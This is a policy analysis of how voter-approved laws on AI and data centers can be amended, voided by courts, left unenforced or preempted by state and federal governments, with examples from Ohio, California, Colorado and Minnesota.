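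Perry's measure addresses this dispute most directly. A developer that wants a tax break from the village must now take out a bond, which works like insurance on its promises. If a company promised $10 million in local tax revenue and delivered $6 million, the village could claim the missing $4 million from the bond. The bond should be fairly cheap for a developer confident in its figures, so refusing to buy one gives residents a reason to doubt the promise. The measure also sets noise limits. More than 87 percent of Perry's voters supported it, a larger share than voted for the ban in Trenton or against the rezonings in Wilmington.

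## What can change or cancel a law made by voters

Legislators can rewrite a law passed by voters, judges can strike it down, and officials can neglect it. The data center ban in Trenton, Ohio, for example, will last only as long as state legislators, the courts and Congress allow. Sponsors try to guard against this when they draft a measure, but a clause that keeps lobbyists from weakening a law usually makes it harder to update too. That is a problem for AI laws, because rules that suit this year's systems may suit next year's badly.

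### Who can rewrite a voted law

A legislature can normally amend or repeal any statute unless the constitution forbids it. The law review note *Power of the Legislature to Amend or Repeal Direct Legislation* calls this a fundamental principle of representative government. Some states make an exception for laws passed by voters. Ballotpedia's *Legislative alteration* lists the rules in the 21 states that have laws passed by voters.

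| State | What legislators can do to a voter-approved statute |
|---|---|
| Ohio, Colorado, Massachusetts and eight others | Amend or repeal it at any time |
| Alaska, Wyoming | Amend it at any time, but not repeal it for two years |
| Washington | Change it only by a two-thirds vote for two years, then by a simple majority |
| North Dakota | The same, but for seven years |
| Nevada | Nothing for three years |
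| Arkansas, Nebraska | Change it by a two-thirds vote |
| Michigan | Change it by a three-fourths vote |
| Arizona | Amend it by a three-fourths vote if the change furthers its purpose; otherwise ask voters |
| California | Ask voters, unless the measure itself allows changes |

Washington's rule seems the best fit for AI. It protects a new law for two years, which gives time to see how it works, but allows urgent corrections if both parties agree. After that, legislators can amend or repeal it like any other statute. Nevada's rule is the worst fit, since even a unanimous legislature can't fix a mistake for three years.

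Where legislators are free to change laws made by voters, they often do. After Ohioans legalized recreational marijuana in November 2023, lawmakers made or proposed changes that included moving tax revenue away from local governments and mandatory jail time for passengers who smoke in a car, according to *Constitutional Limits on Legislative Overrides of Statutory Initiatives in Ohio* (2025). Nationally, legislators had amended 24 of the 152 initiatives that voters approved from 2010 through 2023 and repealed key provisions of another five, according to Ballotpedia's *How many times have state legislatures amended or repealed citizen initiatives?* They had altered 32 percent of the measures approved from 2016 through 2018, but only two of the 53 approved after that. Legislators have had less time to change those newer laws, so the drop may not last.

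Legislators can get around a law made by voters even where strict rules limit changes to it. Arizona voters raised taxes on the wealthy in 2020 to pay for schools, and the next year legislators exempted business earnings from the tax, as Whitesell recounts. Opponents of the exemption tried to repeal it by petition but didn't get enough signatures.

In 2018 Michigan legislators adopted two initiatives on wages and sick leave, which kept them off the ballot, and cut both back after the election. This tactic matters for anyone who bargains with a ballot threat, but the state's supreme court ruled against it in 2024 by four votes to three, the magazine Governing reported. In the same year Utah's supreme court unanimously voided legislators' replacement for a voter-approved law on drawing election districts. That ruling protects initiatives that reform the government itself, so it probably wouldn't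 protect a Utah initiative on chatbots.

Voters have not consistently supported more protection for initiatives. According to Ballotpedia News, Nebraskans adopted their two-thirds rule in 2004, but Coloradans rejected limits on legislators in 2006 and 2008, as did South Dakotans in 2018. The three rejected proposals included other changes, so the results are hard to interpret. Arizonans had a clearer choice in 2022, when 64 percent voted against letting legislators rewrite any initiative that a court had partly struck down, a power the legislators had requested.

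### Three California clauses and a new harm

California's default rule is the strictest in the country, but sponsors can loosen it, so the amendment clause is one of the most important parts of any measure there. The table applies three such clauses to hypothetical harms that the sponsors might not have foreseen.

| | Proposition 22 (gig work) | Proposition 24 (privacy) | Merged chatbot measure (never voted on) |
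|---|---|---|---|
| Votes to amend | Seven-eighths: 70 in the Assembly, 35 in the Senate | Simple majority: 41 and 21 | Two-thirds: 54 and 27 |
| Limit on amendments | Must further the law's purposes and can't change drivers' contractor status | Must further the law's purposes | Must further the law's purposes |
| New harm | An app learns which drivers are short of money and offers them less | Employers use software that guesses from workers' voices who is pregnant | A chatbot imitates a child's dead parent |
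| Legislators' response | A ban might need 70 and 35 votes | A ban needs 41 and 21 votes | A ban needs 54 and 27 votes |

Under Proposition 24, legislators could act within weeks. A ban on inferring whether someone is pregnant would clearly protect privacy, so it would be hard to challenge. The privacy agency might also be able to restrict the practice without a new law.

The merged measure would have been slower to change, but legislators could still have amended it. Its stated purposes, in the text that Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed, included prohibiting designs that create emotional dependence in children, so a ban on the imitation would have furthered them. Adam's Law passed with 64 and 39 votes, well above the two-thirds threshold. A harm caused by the measure itself would have been harder to fix. If the age-estimation software it required had leaked children's face scans, legislators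 could probably have tightened the security rules. But requiring age checks was one of the measure's listed purposes, so dropping them would have taken another popular vote.

Proposition 22 is the hardest to change. Gigafact, a fact-checking project, calls its seven-eighths vote requirement for amendments unusually high. The 2025 bill that let drivers unionize passed with 60 votes in the Assembly and 28 in the Senate, so a pay rule with the same support would fail if it counted as an amendment.

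Judges would decide whether a ban on exploiting drivers' debts counts as an amendment to Proposition 22. The California Supreme Court has held that legislators can still act by an ordinary majority on a related but distinct subject, or on something that an initiative neither authorizes nor forbids. Proposition 22 guarantees drivers minimum pay and lets the companies set the price of each trip. Drivers could argue that the ban is a separate subject, while the companies could argue that it rewrites the pay system voters approved. The court's doctrine gives legislators more room to act than the vote thresholds suggest, especially on harms that nobody foresaw when the initiative was written. But legislators can't be sure a law falls within that room until a court rules, which may take years.

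### Protection and its price

Sponsors defend these clauses by arguing that, after voters have decided, companies can return to the legislature every year to ask for small exceptions that few people notice. Business groups began asking for changes to California's 2018 privacy law within six weeks of its passage, and a sponsor who wanted to reverse such changes would have to pay for another petition.

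Courts enforce the requirement that amendments further a law's purposes. Voters approved Proposition 103, which controls insurance rates, in 1988. In 1990 legislators exempted surety companies (which guarantee that others will meet their obligations) from those controls. The state supreme court voided the exemption in 1995 because it didn't further the measure's purposes.

Opponents reply that a strong clause protects whatever the sponsor wrote, including mistakes and provisions that benefit the sponsor. John Bennett of the technology watchdog CITED made this argument against the merged chatbot measure in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He warned that the state couldn't simply change the law in a year or two to address new dangers. He also thought the sponsors had their tactics backward, since advocates usually propose something very strong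 and then use it to bargain with legislators.

A high vote threshold is a crude answer to lobbying because it makes improvements as hard to pass as rollbacks. Mactaggart's approach in Proposition 24 combines a low threshold with a requirement that amendments further the law's stated purposes, so it mainly obstructs rollbacks. This works only if the public shares those purposes. Proposition 22's purposes include protecting drivers' contractor status, so requiring amendments to further them mostly protects the companies.

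### One subject at a time

In many states, a court can also throw out an initiative for covering more than one subject. The limit is meant to keep sponsors from attaching an unpopular rule to a popular one. In 2020, 54 percent of South Dakota voters approved a constitutional amendment legalizing recreational marijuana. The state's supreme court voided it a year later because it also dealt with medical marijuana and hemp.

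California's test is looser, requiring that the parts of a measure be reasonably related to one another and to a common purpose. The state's supreme court still removed from the 2000 ballot a measure that combined a cut in legislators' pay with a new way of drawing election districts.

Common Sense Media's first initiative combined chatbot rules, claims against social media companies and a ban on phones in schools. It would probably have passed California's test as a measure on children's safety online. It might well have failed in Massachusetts, where the court that struck down the gig companies' 2022 measure required a much closer connection between a measure's parts. Sponsors of broad AI measures face the same risk. Alexander Oldham's proposed commission would have covered both dangerous systems and displaced workers' share of AI's benefits, and an opponent could have argued that safety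 and income are separate subjects.

### Free speech and other constitutional limits

Voter approval gives a law no extra protection against challenges under the US Constitution. In 1981 the Supreme Court struck down a limit on campaign contributions that voters in Berkeley, California, had approved, and held that it was irrelevant who had enacted the limit.

The First Amendment is the main legal threat to rules on what software may produce. If a court finds that a rule restricts speech based on its content, the state usually has to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because it failed this test.

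AI companies now make similar arguments. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, claiming that the state was forcing developers to build the state's views into their products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026). In July xAI challenged a Minnesota law that bans software for creating realistic nude images of real people ("nudification"), with penalties of $500,000 per violation. A federal judge refused to block that law in September, mainly because of the company's delay of almost three months and the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that the judge also found that the state's interest in protecting the public weighed heavily against xAI. The company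 has appealed, so the case doesn't yet show how courts will treat limits on AI output.

The merged chatbot measure regulated both content and business conduct. Its rule against chatbots telling children they are human applied to what a chatbot says, while its limits on targeted advertising would have been easier to defend as rules about business conduct. The risk assessments it required were also open to legal challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made companies assess whether their services might show children harmful material, because the law forced companies to express opinions about speech. The chatbot measure's sponsors had included a clause that would have kept the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

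State officials can also decline to defend a law made by voters. After Californians banned same-sex marriage in 2008, a federal judge struck down the ban, and the state's governor and attorney general declined to appeal. The measure's sponsors appealed instead, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that they had no standing to do so. The same could happen to an AI measure that a future attorney general dislikes.

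### When officials don't carry it out

Some laws survive every challenge and still change little. Carrying out an initiative may require several officials who opposed it or would rather spend the money elsewhere. In *When Does Government Limit the Impact of Voter Initiatives?* (2004), Elisabeth Gerber, Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argue that such officials comply fully only if they give up little by doing so, or if someone can notice and penalize their noncompliance. Many winning initiatives therefore have less effect than their text would suggest.

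In Missouri, for example, voters expanded Medicaid by constitutional amendment in 2020, but legislators declined to pay for it and the governor withdrew the plan. The state's supreme court had to order the expansion the following year. In that case, the failure was public and the people left out could sue.

Compliance with AI rules is harder to monitor. Under the merged chatbot measure, audits couldn't have begun until at least 180 days after the attorney general wrote rules for them, and the measure set no deadline for writing those rules. An attorney general with other priorities could have delayed the audits for years. The full audit reports would also have been confidential, so parents would have had trouble telling whether a company was complying. Bellingham's ban on facial recognition handles this better because the city must notify people it wrongly identified, who then have a reason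 to complain.

### States against cities

Local votes are the easiest to override, because state legislators can displace most city laws with an ordinary statute. In November 2014, voters in Denton, Texas, banned hydraulic fracturing, a method of extracting oil and gas. Six months later, the state passed a law that took the decision away from cities, and two years after that it also overrode Austin's rules for ride-hailing drivers. In 2016, Colorado's supreme court struck down a similar fracturing ban approved by voters in Longmont because it conflicted with existing state law.

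Like gas wells, data centers create a local nuisance and revenue that spreads across the state, so legislators who want the investment have a reason to follow Texas. Ohio's constitution lets cities adopt local regulations only if they don't conflict with the state's general laws, so a statewide law on where data centers may go could override the bans in Trenton and Piqua. The statewide amendment that Conserve Ohio wants would remove that risk, because legislators can't override the constitution, but it needs several hundred thousand signatures.

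### Federal preemption

Preemption is the rule that a higher level of government's law overrides a lower one's. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, whether legislators or voters passed it, and this includes state constitutional amendments that voters approved.

Only Congress, or an agency using power Congress gave it, can displace state laws. The president can't do so by himself, so President Trump's order of December 11, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found too burdensome. States with such laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill preempting state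 laws that conflicted with the president's policy.

The order's exceptions cover most of what voters have decided about AI so far. Under the order, the draft bill should not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or state governments' own use of AI. The order doesn't exempt rules on automated decisions about jobs and loans, such as those that came from Proposition 24.

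These exceptions limit what the White House asks of Congress but not whom the task force may sue. Even with the exception for child-safety laws, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI … What Does it Mean?* urged supporters to tell the administration that those laws weren't burdensome. That caution looks reasonable now, because in August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI against Minnesota's nudification ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The ban protects adults as well as children, so the department could say that the exception didn't apply.

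The administration's first court action against a state AI law was in Colorado, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*. The Justice Department joined xAI's suit and argued that the law violated equal protection, partly because it required companies to prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex. Both sides agreed to pause the case because legislators might replace the law. Legislators then replaced it, and the new version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*.

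If California voters had passed such a law, legislators couldn't have rewritten it to satisfy xAI unless its amendment clause allowed them to. This would have denied the company a quick victory, but the state would also have had to defend the text with all its flaws.

Lawsuits have limited power to overturn state AI laws without an act of Congress. The order also told the task force to argue that these laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. In the most relevant precedent, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld California's Proposition 12, a ballot initiative that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in tight pens, even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A state rule on chatbots that treats all companies alike would have a similar defense.

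Congress has tried several times to do what the order can't. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In November Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). In March 2026 the White House, in *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked Congress to leave states free to enforce "generally applicable" laws that protect children. Child-safety advocates worried that a law naming chatbots might not count as generally applicable, because it applies to one technology.

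In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They soon replaced it with the FRONTIER Act. A safety advocate quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed the act's narrower preemption.

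The House bill H.R. 9925 is an example of narrow preemption. According to a summary by the policy tracker PRIA, it would bar states from putting new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits of those risks, or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. Under a law like that, a chatbot initiative would survive, but a state commission like the one Oldham proposed could lose much of its power over developers.

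In September, Senate negotiators were working on a broader bill that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, and any still pending when its term ends in January will expire.

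Democrats will then control both chambers. A preemption law will need their votes and either Trump's signature or enough support to override his veto. In a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees this as an opening for light regulation. Democrats are more likely to accept some preemption in return for federal safeguards, but either side may prefer no law to the other's terms. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect states' differing rules to outlast the election, though they think a federal standard is possible.

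### Does a popular vote make a law harder to override?

A law passed by voters has no special legal protection from legislators, except in states that limit their power to change it. It may still have some political protection. Donovan (2007), in *Constraints to Citizen-Initiated Laws*, quotes the view that legislators who are free to tamper with a successful initiative are still unlikely to try. Legislators left about four in five initiatives alone, which is consistent with this view but is weak evidence for it, because most ordinary laws also go unamended for years. Political protection failed in Washington, D.C., where voters ended the lower minimum wage for tipped workers in 2018 and the city council repealed their measure. Voters passed it again in 2022 by a larger margin, and in 2025 the council voted to repeal part of it.

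Unlike state legislators, most members of Congress don't answer to the people who voted on a state's initiative. California elects 52 of the 435 members of the House and two of the 100 senators, so almost 90 percent of Congress could vote to cancel a California initiative without upsetting any constituents who had voted for it.

Congress may be more willing to protect a law when voters in many states have passed similar ones. Californians legalized medical marijuana in 1996 while federal law still banned it, and in 2005 the Supreme Court confirmed that federal agents could enforce the ban there. By 2014 more than 20 states had legalized it, many of them by initiative, and Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with their programs. The federal ban remained, but members of Congress from those states had a reason to protect what their voters had chosen.

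Trump's order made an exception for child safety before any state had voted on a chatbot measure, so a cause can win protection by being popular with both parties. Opposition to data centers now has votes behind it as well. Members of Congress from Ohio who backed a bill to cancel local bans would be overruling 18 communities in their own state. Members from Virginia and Texas, which have the most data centers but no statewide initiative process, would face no such record of local votes.
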